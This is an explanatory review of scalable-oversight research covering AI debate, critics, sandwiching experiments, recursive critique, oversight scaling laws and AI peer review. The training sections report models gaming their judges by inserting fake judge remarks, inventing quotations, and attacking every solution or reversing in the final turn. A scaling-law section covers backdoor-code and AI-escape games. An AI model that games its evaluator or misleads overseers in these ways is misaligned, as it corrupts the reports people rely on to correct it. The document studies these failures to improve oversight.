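Votes worked better than single judges. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts, weighting them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Under this rule, two people who approve a proposal with confidences of 40 and 50 lose to one who rejects it with a confidence of 95. Simple majority voting reached 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before their discussion and 62.2% after it.

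The AI judges' results varied by model. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy, which removed over a third of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. A debate between stronger models lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what it would get by guessing.

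Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic and put them in panels. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When all three judges were copies of the same model, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer 26% of the time, while those who were wrong did so 18% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, outvoted judges gave up their answer more often when they were wrong, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. Because the mixed panels varied both models and personas, the results don't show which of the two helped.

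### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two papers' results overlap, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions about AI judges. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit for several judges, and Carro and colleagues found one for GPT-5.2. Much of the remaining difference relates to the debaters' tasks.

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer, so its disagreement was evidence that the answer was wrong. If a critic classifies 85% of answers correctly, a judge who always copies it will be right 85% of the time, even without understanding the argument. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater to each side, so the debaters always disagreed. A judge who always copied the same debater would be right half the time, and could do better only by weighing the arguments or already knowing the answer.

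The arguments were also harder to check. In a programming task, the critic can name an input for which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. A judge who has to decide whether a market for supersonic flight existed in the 1970s sees two confident accounts and cannot look anything up. But the AI judges already knew many of these facts, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues told some judges to believe something false but also to revise that belief if the debate gave them good reason, and these judges may have struggled to follow both instructions.

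These designs resemble different ways for a funder to get a second opinion. Hiring a neutral AI reviewer, free to approve or object, is closer to the design of Elasky and colleagues. Paying an AI system to attack every application is closer to that of Carro and colleagues. The funder then needs a judge who can evaluate the attacks, because the system will attack sound applications too.

### Training models to win debates

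Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but the experiments so far have mostly tested models that had not been trained to debate. Training could improve the debaters' arguments or teach them to manipulate the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success with such training, after an earlier attempt had shown no significant gain, but it used questions about a text hidden from the judge.

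In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems that the judge, the weaker Flash Lite, could see. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, rewards a model according to an AI judge's verdicts. Reward hacking happens when the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing better work. The team checked the answers only to measure progress and never used them in this training.

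The researchers first trained a solver alone. The judge's approval of its answers kept rising while their accuracy peaked and then fell, so the solver would have seemed to improve steadily to anyone without the correct answers. It had learned to insert remarks written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

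In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver didn't win. Accuracy then stayed near its peak as training continued. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without debate. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The sustained accuracy is probably the more useful result, because without the correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

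Training did not make the critic honest. It almost never confirmed correct solutions after training, even though one prompt told it to, because it was rewarded only when the solver lost. It learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply largely made up for the weaker judge, so rebuttals may be useful in training even though they made no difference with the untrained debaters in the study by Elasky and colleagues.

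All of this depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for the critic. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, which the judge tended to believe, and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore think that players trained by debate will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers trained another critic with the right answers as a guide. It learned to recognise bad solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, so finding the flaw in a paper and getting a weaker reader to accept it are evidently different skills.

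In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on competition maths with a small Llama model as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by consultancy and by training on the correct answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to attack every one in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

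Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the models and left them too little to learn. The results come from one training run per protocol, and Wells and colleagues acknowledge that they refined the debate prompts more than the consultancy ones.

A judge that rejects good work may be tolerable if the aim is only to train a better solver, since the solver improved anyway. However, a funder who relied on the judge's verdicts would turn down sound proposals, and an investor who did so would avoid bad companies but miss many good ones.

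In a cheaper experiment, reported in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, a model writes many solutions and submits the one that a weak judge scores highest. Applicants can already do something similar. On some programming problems, choosing from up to 20 solutions this way gave less accurate answers than picking at random. Adding a critic reversed the effect. On a set of logic puzzles, however, choosing by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

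Also choosing the most damaging critique brought no measurable improvement, so an ordinary critic may be enough. But in early trials by Kenton and colleagues, an untrained critic did no better than no critic. Both findings could be true if ordinary critics can cope with an applicant who tries 20 drafts but not with one who has trained on the judge for a long time. Arcadia Alignment raises this possibility itself. Its main results cover only 28 questions.

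### Resolving disagreements instead of arguing them out

A debater that realises its opponent is right has no reason to admit it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting it concede. Two AI experts start with different answers. In each round they look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and then either keep their answer or adopt the other one. The judge only has to confirm the result if they agree, and otherwise at least knows where they disagree.

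Judges were 62.1% accurate on expert-level science and general-knowledge questions with this method, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the method beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the experts' confidence matches how often they are right.

To see why, suppose there are 100 disputes in which one of the two experts is right, and the judge is so weak that it can only guess between them. Debate gives 50 correct verdicts. Suppose that under the new method the experts agree on the right answer in 60 cases, agree on the wrong one in 20 and remain divided in 20. The judge accepts every agreement and guesses the rest, which gives 70 correct verdicts. But it has also accepted 20 wrong answers, and nothing distinguishes them from the 60 right answers the experts agreed on.

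Jiang and colleagues call such a case an agreement trap. It could be common when both experts are copies of one model, since in panels of identical AI judges, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones. The proof and the evaluation also assume that the experts are broadly honest. The method therefore moves most of the trust from the judge to the experts, which is sensible only if there is reason to trust them. It also offers no protection against an error that both experts make from the start, because it applies only when their initial answers differ.

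### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

People may be as easy to exploit as AI judges. Kenton and colleagues summarise *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) as showing that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same effect in AI agents that do research.

A single persuasive adviser is dangerous because it can make people more confident without making them more accurate, as consultancy did in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after debates. Among people who had read a debate, verdicts given with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were correct 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. A funder could act on the high-confidence verdicts and send the others for further checks, but only about 28% of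 verdicts reached that level of confidence.

More persuasive AI systems needn't make debate worse, because both sides become more persuasive, and Khan and colleagues found that the honest side gained more. Their judges couldn't read the text being debated, however, and an honest debater could refute a lie by quoting the text. Carro and colleagues used debaters that hadn't been trained to persuade the particular judges they faced. Their results therefore don't show how people would fare against a critic trained on human judges for as long as Wells and colleagues trained theirs on an AI judge.

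### From known answers to work that nobody can check

Nearly everything in these experiments depends on the researchers knowing the right answer. The DeepMind team could tell that the solver was fooling the judge only because they could see the solver's accuracy fall as the judge's approval rose. Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training doesn't help on tasks with checkable answers, it almost certainly won't help with vaguer work.

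Success is harder to extrapolate. A critic of a program can point to an input that breaks it, but a critic of a research plan may have only a plausible worry, which a dishonest critic could produce just as easily. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning when there is no objective answer. They also graded only final answers, so a right number reached by faulty reasoning counted as a success. Reviewers of scientific papers are often meant to assess the reasoning itself.

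The share of good work also differs. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, the stronger proposers were right 55–78% of the time, while only 5% of the funder's 1,000 proposals were sound. If debate cut the lax judge's false-positive rate from 10% to 3%, the judge would pass about 29 unsound proposals instead of 95, and 61% of its approvals would be sound instead of 32%. A 7-point reduction is within the range that Elasky and colleagues measured on code and logic, but nobody has shown that debate would achieve it on grant proposals.

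Elasky and colleagues recommend that users find out in advance whether their critic is better than their judge at recognising wrong answers. To do this, a funder would need cases where the correct answer is already known. Even in maths and programming, Elasky and colleagues had to abandon several collections of problems because the supposedly correct answers were too often wrong.

Wells and colleagues suggest using known answers more modestly, by mixing some already solved problems into training and checking whether the judge gets worse on them. This might reveal many tricks for fooling the judge, because Kenton and colleagues found that such tricks carried over to new problems more easily than skill at maths did. It would not reveal a trick that works only on claims nobody can check.

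## Experiments with AI critics and layers of AI evaluators

Bowman and colleagues proposed studying oversight on tasks that specialists can do but laypeople can't, building on a 2021 design by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. In this design, the AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who mark the results at the end. Cotra's example is a group with no medical training trying to make a language model give sound medical advice. The model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, but also debunked studies and uninformed social media posts.

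### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022. Their participants could chat freely with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some answered exam questions from MMLU, and others had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

On the exam questions, people alone scored 57%, the model alone scored 66% at best, and people with the model scored 75%. On the story questions, the scores were 49%, 67% and 77% respectively. Participants found ways to test the model, such as asking about each option in a separate conversation, or asking for a quotation and then looking for it in the story.

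The experiment was small and gave participants some help that a real overseer wouldn't have. Bowman and colleagues told them the right answer after each question so that they could learn which tactics worked. They also excluded two of the ten participants, who had done far better than the others without the model. Even when participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

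In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and doubted that people had evaluated the model's arguments on the exam questions. Conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for a wrong one, and people did best on questions they answered without consulting the model. People may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions might also lead to longer conversations.

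By a rough calculation, trusting the model could account for the whole gain. Suppose people knew 43 of every 100 answers and guessed the other 57 from four options. They would score 57% alone, as the participants did. If they accepted the model's answers to those 57 questions, and it was right 57% of the time (its score with a simple prompt), they would score about 76%. The participants scored 75% with the model. The model may have done worse on the questions that people didn't know, in which case the participants must have made up the difference by actually evaluating some of its answers.

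Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in the story questions, where people had no relevant knowledge to start with, so those results are better evidence that people can check a model's answers, at least when they have a text to search. Answering what you know and trusting the model on the rest helps only while you know things that the model doesn't. A funder who can't assess any of the proposals would just be accepting the AI judge's verdicts.

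### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

People tend to look for information that supports what they already believe and to discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An overseer who knows that an AI system is usually right starts out inclined to believe it. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people could still catch such a system's mistakes.

In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who chatted with it scored 69%. Others also saw the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

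People had much more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI. Half of them also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

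People with the suggestions scored 73% and people without them scored 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so accepting all its answers would have worked as well as about 16 hours of research per person. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped somewhat, but it did not expose most of the mistakes. One participant became more confident in a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

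Finding no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search never turns up evidence against a right answer. If the search would expose a wrong answer half the time, finding nothing should raise confidence to 86%. If it would expose only one wrong answer in ten, confidence should rise to just 77%. A non-expert in surgery has little idea how likely her search is to expose a wrong answer, and neither does an investor looking for problems with an unfamiliar technology.

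Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on laypeople, and experts might do better. They argue that future studies should compare oversight methods with simply asking the model, because they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method beat a leading model that was free to argue for the answer it preferred. Consultancy, the usual comparison in debate experiments, is easier to beat.

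### Errors found and errors invented

An AI critic might help people find mistakes when they don't know where to look. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find errors in computer code. CriticGPT found many real bugs but also reported some that didn't exist. People who worked with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone.

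A critic that reports every error it suspects will catch more real errors and raise more false alarms than a cautious one. A funder should choose between them by comparing the harm done by a missed error with the harm done by a false alarm. Suppose a funder uses a critic to screen the lax judge's 140 approvals, of which 45 are sound, and drops every proposal the critic objects to. An eager critic objects to 90% of the unsound proposals and 40% of the sound ones, while a cautious critic objects to 60% and 5% respectively.

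The eager critic leaves about 36 proposals, 27 of them sound, and the cautious critic leaves about 81, 43 of them sound. If each project costs 1 and a sound one returns 3, the funder gains about 45 with the eager critic and 48 with the cautious one, but loses 5 without a critic. If a sound project returns only 2, the funder does clearly better with the eager critic, gaining about 18 rather than 5.

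### Finding the actual flaw

A critic can also be right that work is flawed but wrong about why. Most oversight experiments wouldn't detect this, because they record only whether the judge accepted or rejected the answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collected long solutions to difficult problems, after experts had checked the reasoning in each solution and identified any errors. AI models had to say whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, name the error. The table gives the best model's result on each task. The first column is an F1 score for recognising correct solutions, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages in the other two.

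| Material | Best model: right or flawed? (F1 out of 100) | Best model: names the flaw | Human experts: name the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 94 | 80% | 34% |
| Solutions to graduate-level science problems | 80 | 69% | Not tested |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 97 | 77% | 60% |
| Faulty arguments that reach the right verdict on a program | Not tested | 40% | 26% |
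| Sentences in answers about surgery | 94 | 82% | 85% |

The models, which date from 2025 and earlier, did well. But the very low human score on the medical questions comes from one clinician, and several working together might have done much better. Some models were much better at noticing that something was wrong than at saying what it was. On the science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling right solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaws.

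The models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict for a bad reason. Human experts often missed these flaws too, or disagreed about what the flaw was, so some of the low scores may be due to ambiguity. A funder who cares only about the verdict loses nothing in such a case, but a judge that relies on bad reasons may give the wrong verdict on a different kind of work.

Knowing the right answer makes flaws easier to find. When OpenAI's o3 model had the correct science solutions alongside the flawed ones, its account of the first error matched the experts' 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model that didn't have the correct solutions. A critic won't have the right answer for comparison when it judges work that nobody can check.

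The test relied on a Claude model to judge whether each reported error matched the one the experts had found, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have favoured certain ways of describing errors. Attempts to name the flaw are also easier to score in an exam answer than in a real paper, where reviewers may disagree about what counts as a flaw.

### Critiques of critiques

If people can't evaluate a piece of work, they might still be able to evaluate a critique of it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) extended this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, proposing that judging a critique is easier than writing one, that judging a critique of a critique is easier still, and so on.

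In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a first-level critic compares two answers to a multiple-choice question and then gives its own answer. A second-level critic also reads two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic reads two second-level critiques as well. At first, 32 graduates filled all of these roles. On 64 high-school maths questions, accuracy was 66% for direct answers, 83% for first-level critiques, 91% at the second level and 94% at the third.

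Some of that gain came from the extra work. One third-level verdict takes about as much effort as seven direct answers, and a majority vote among seven such answers scored 86%. A vote among three second-level critics scored 91%, less than two questions behind the third level. The third level had a clearer advantage on an English test, where it scored 67% and a vote among second-level critics scored 63%.

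Wen and colleagues then had two AI models from the Qwen2.5 family write the answers and critiques for questions the AI answered better than the participants did. People judged only the last layer. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Task and model | People alone | AI's answers | People judge answers | People judge critiques | People judge critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
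| Maths, 7B model | 44 | 46 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Maths, 72B model | 44 | 63 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, 7B model | 34 | 52 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, 72B model | 34 | 66 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

People who read the AI's answers scored 2 to 7 points higher than the AI in all four cases, so they weren't just copying it. The benefit of further layers is much less clear. The last layer did worse than the one before it in three of the four cases and better in the fourth. If each figure covers 64 questions, the drops were only one to three questions and the gain was five.

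The choice of questions also favoured the method. Wen and colleagues wanted questions on which the model's answers varied, so they left out any that it always got wrong. This removed the model's most consistent errors, which a funder relying on one AI judge most needs to catch.

In a test without people, more layers of critics didn't help when the bottom layer's answers were both wrong, which shows why those errors matter. Recursive reward modelling has the same weakness. Qwen2.5 14B reached the right answer 56% of the time when it criticised one right and one wrong answer, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong, and only 1.3% at the third level. Google's Gemma 2 9B recovered from two wrong answers 14% of the time at the first level but under 3% at the third.

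### How often a chain of overseers holds

Layers can also form a chain in which each trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent who tries to get past it, and measured skill with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If the guard has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the guard's chance of winning is

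1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equally rated players each win half the time. A guard that is 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as a guard and as an opponent in each of four games. They compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted lines to the results and calculated how often oversight with the best number of layers would succeed if the final opponent were 400 points above the first guard in general ability.

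| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out a hidden enemy in a group game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who tosses a coin would score 50%, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. More encouragingly, better judges did better at debate, while better debaters were no more successful at deceiving them. This held on three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth neither side improved much. In backdoor code, by contrast, attackers gained more from general ability than guards did. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

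Adding layers doesn't always help. Suppose guards and opponents of the same general ability are evenly matched, and one point of general ability is worth one point in the game. A single guard facing an opponent 400 points stronger wins 9% of the time. If that gap is split into four steps of 100 points, each guard wins 36% of the time, but all four have to win, which happens less than 2% of the time. If the game instead gives guards a 400-point advantage, the overall chance of success is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. Finding a game that favours the guards is therefore more useful than adding guards.

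When every layer has to work, the whole chain can be much less reliable than any single layer. If each of four layers succeeds 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the chain succeeds about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). For the chain to reach 99%, each layer would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

The layers probably do not fail independently, because developers often build successive models from similar data and each layer depends on the one before. If all four layers fail on the same cases, the chain still succeeds 95% of the time. But a flaw that the first layer misses might also make the next overseer more lenient. If this cut the success rate of the last three layers to 85% each, the chain would succeed only 58% of the time. Engels and colleagues say that dependence could reduce or worsen errors. They tested only single steps, so the success rates for whole chains are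 calculations. Shared failures do more harm when layers act as successive filters, because four filters that all miss the same errors catch no more of them than one would.

### A tournament for research ideas

Google has used AI debates and Elo ratings to choose among research ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Google's Gemini models that takes a research goal and returns a ranked list of hypotheses. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another reviews them for plausibility and novelty. A ranking agent then compares them in pairs, simulating a scientific debate for each pair and picking a winner. The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating.

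Other parts of the system rewrite and combine the leading hypotheses, which then re-enter the tournament. The system also looks for recurring reasons why ideas win or lose and feeds these back into later rounds. In Google's tests, telling the ranking agent to stage a debate improved its rankings and made them less sensitive to the order of the two ideas being compared.

Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses earned higher ratings than earlier ones. An AI judge decides who wins in this tournament, whereas in chess the rules do, so higher ratings could mean that the ideas improved, became more appealing to the judge, or both. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't rest on independent ground truth.

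Experts also ranked Co-Scientist's ideas against those of three other AI models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36 (1 is best, 4 is worst). Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so this is only weak evidence that experts preferred its ideas.

Laboratory tests provide better evidence about individual ideas. The largest set tested Co-Scientist's suggestions for repurposing existing drugs to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with patients who had received many treatments, and Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in the disease instead.

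The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of non-cancerous cells took 180. But for two of the other three types of leukaemia cell it took 870 and 1,750, so KIRA6 was less effective against them than against the non-cancerous cells. Of seven drug combinations the researchers tested, five were synergistic in one type of leukaemia cell and three in another, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict.

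For liver fibrosis (scarring), Co-Scientist proposed three targets and drugs that act on them. Two of the drugs reduced scarring in small lab-grown models of the liver. These are all early results, and Gottweis and colleagues stress that success in cells doesn't guarantee success in patients.

These tests show that the system can suggest ideas worth testing, but they provide little evidence of whether the tournament ranks ideas well. The drug experiments covered only ideas that experts had selected from the highly ranked ones. Lower-ranked ideas might have done just as well after the same selection. To test the ranking, researchers would have to include some low-ranked ideas, ideally without telling the experts or the laboratory which they were.

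One case comes closer to testing the ranking. Researchers at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. The DNA is packaged in particles that attach to the tails of different viruses, which lets it enter a wider range of bacteria. The researchers gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked it to explain the spread. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their discovery. The tournament ranked a correct idea first without being given the answer, but this was only one question, and the researchers had chosen it because they already knew the answer.

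## AI judges tested where the right answer is known

Co-Scientist ranked the right explanation first in the Imperial College case, but one success doesn't show how often an AI judge is wrong. To measure that, researchers need many pieces of work whose quality they know. They can plant errors in papers, ask experts for their opinions, or wait to see which articles leading journals accept, which experiments succeed and which companies make money. Some of these are much better evidence of quality than others.

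### Planted errors in clinical trials

In a 2008 study, 607 peer reviewers assessed reports of clinical trials that contained deliberate errors, such as a faulty method of randomly assigning patients. The reviewers, who didn't know about the errors, found only 27% of them. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California repeated the test with 15 AI models in *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, according to the Polish technology site GeekWeek, and the weakest model found more than half.

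The comparison is a little unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had asked them to list every error, so many may have stopped once they found a flaw serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a language model doesn't stop looking. The models also had the benefit of standards for conducting trials that weren't yet common in 2008. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes a test with nine planted errors in which reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found at most one. A reviewer who stops after finding one fatal error scores only 11% on such a test but still correctly advises the editor to reject the paper.

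The models might also have read about the 2008 study during training. To rule this out, Rust's team planted the same 14 kinds of error in 58 trials published in 2026, mostly after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. Opus 5.5 found 99% of these errors, so it probably wasn't relying on memory.

AI models also did the marking. Fable 5 and Opus 5 compared each review with a fixed answer key, according to Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. An answer key leaves much less room for favouritism than a general rating of quality, but Anthropic made both markers and the winning model, so it would be useful for people to check a sample of the marks.

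The models also reported faults in 14–29% of cases where the researchers hadn't altered the paper. Some of these reports may have been correct. The models found fault with articles in leading medical journals, most often because the conclusions went further than the results. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an unaltered paper, so the true rate of false alarms is uncertain.

This false-alarm rate matters a great deal when serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 submitted papers have a serious error, and the judge catches all ten but also objects to 14–29% of the sound papers. It will flag 23 to 36 papers, most of them sound. If the 14% instead applied separately to each of the 14 kinds of error, and the false alarms were independent, about 88% of sound papers would receive at least one false alarm. An editor can check each objection, since a specific error is fairly easy to confirm,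 but rejecting every flagged paper would mean rejecting many sound ones.

### Errors that nobody planted

Researchers can only plant errors of kinds they have thought of. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* instead tested models on 83 published papers with 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. No model found more than about 21% of the errors. The models were tested in 2025 and are now out of date. Rust's team planted its errors but also used newer models, so the difference between the two results doesn't show how much harder real errors are to find.

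*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested whether models could tell if published clinical trials met CONSORT, a set of minimum standards for reporting such trials. The models could recognise what a trial had reported well, but they couldn't reliably detect omissions or flaws in the method. A judge like this would be much better at confirming good work than at catching bad work, so it would poorly suit a funder worried about false positives.

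Corrections and retractions also give an incomplete answer key, because they cover only the errors that somebody found and admitted. A model that found a new error would be marked wrong. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, avoided this problem by asking experts to check what the AI reported. Their checker, built on GPT-5, looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas. The experts confirmed 263 of the 316 reported mistakes they examined (83%). This is good evidence that the checker's reports are worth reading, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the checker missed.

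For the same reason, the checker can't show how many errors the literature really contains. It found an average of 3.8 errors per paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. Researchers may have become less careful, or papers may contain more formulas and figures to check.

An AI judge can go further and rerun the experiments. Researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents do this for papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, another major AI conference. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. Many of the claims might be false, or the agents might often have failed to run the experiments properly. Someone would have to repeat a sample of the failed reproductions by hand to find out.

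Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist in Hangzhou, noticed that his AI model's boiling points for certain molecules kept differing from those in a widely used reference database. He assumed that the model was wrong until he read the original papers and found that the errors were in the database. A test that used the database as ground truth would have counted these correct answers as mistakes.

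### Reviews that experts prefer

Most of what a reviewer does, such as judging whether a theory is interesting or an argument is well framed, can't be checked against a known right answer, so researchers often ask experts which of two reviews is better. King and Worthington (2026) did this in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, using reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal.

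They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had a Claude Opus model review the same papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews and preferred Claude's every time, Times Higher Education reports. Three former editors of leading journals ranked ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred Claude's in 87% of comparisons. Claude's reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and sources. King had expected the study to justify human reviewing, but he now thinks rapidPeer will have to change what it does.

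The editors' preference is the more important result, because AI judges may favour text written by AI. If each editor ranked all ten pairs, 87% means they preferred the AI's review in 26 of 30 comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, the margin of error would run from about 70% to 95%, but it is wider because they cover only ten pairs. The editors probably did prefer the AI's reviews in general, but it is uncertain by how much.

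The political scientist Musgrave objects that neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 saw the papers. They could tell whether a review was clear, thorough and well organised, but they often couldn't tell whether its criticisms were true. Someone who hasn't read the paper may well prefer a review with twelve specific criticisms, four of them false, to one with three criticisms that are all true, although the author would waste time on the four false ones.

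Musgrave also notes that the study scored reviews against a fixed list of criteria, whereas a good human reviewer may concentrate on the one or two points that matter most to the editor. He would have liked a placebo test to separate style from substance. An AI could rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing their criticisms. If judges then liked them as much as the AI's own reviews, the original preference would have been for the style. A test could also insert false criticisms into the AI's reviews and see whether judges who had the paper noticed.

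Musgrave himself had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper, and was convinced by its criticism that the paper overstated its conclusions. He could assess this criticism because he had read the paper. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, regards the study as limited evidence that AI reviews can help authors improve their papers, but thinks the decision to publish still needs an accountable editor. This distinction is sensible because an author can ignore a false criticism, whereas a funder who relies on the verdict might reject the project because of it.

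Other comparisons have given mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. Two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI's higher on five of seven criteria. Zancanaro and colleagues argue that reviews should ultimately be judged by whether they agree with the journal's final decision. But this measure favours the human reviewers, because editors normally read the human reviews before deciding.

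Agreement with experts is a limited test even when the experts have read the work. According to *Just Ask the Model*, GPT-5 Pro's rankings of research papers agree with those of human experts about as well as the experts' rankings agree with each other. This is a low bar, because experts don't agree much. Suppose any two experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.3. If their errors are independent, each expert's ratings have a correlation of about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3) with true quality. A model that also had a correlation of 0.3 with each expert could be as good a judge as they are, or it could be a worse judge that shares their prejudices.

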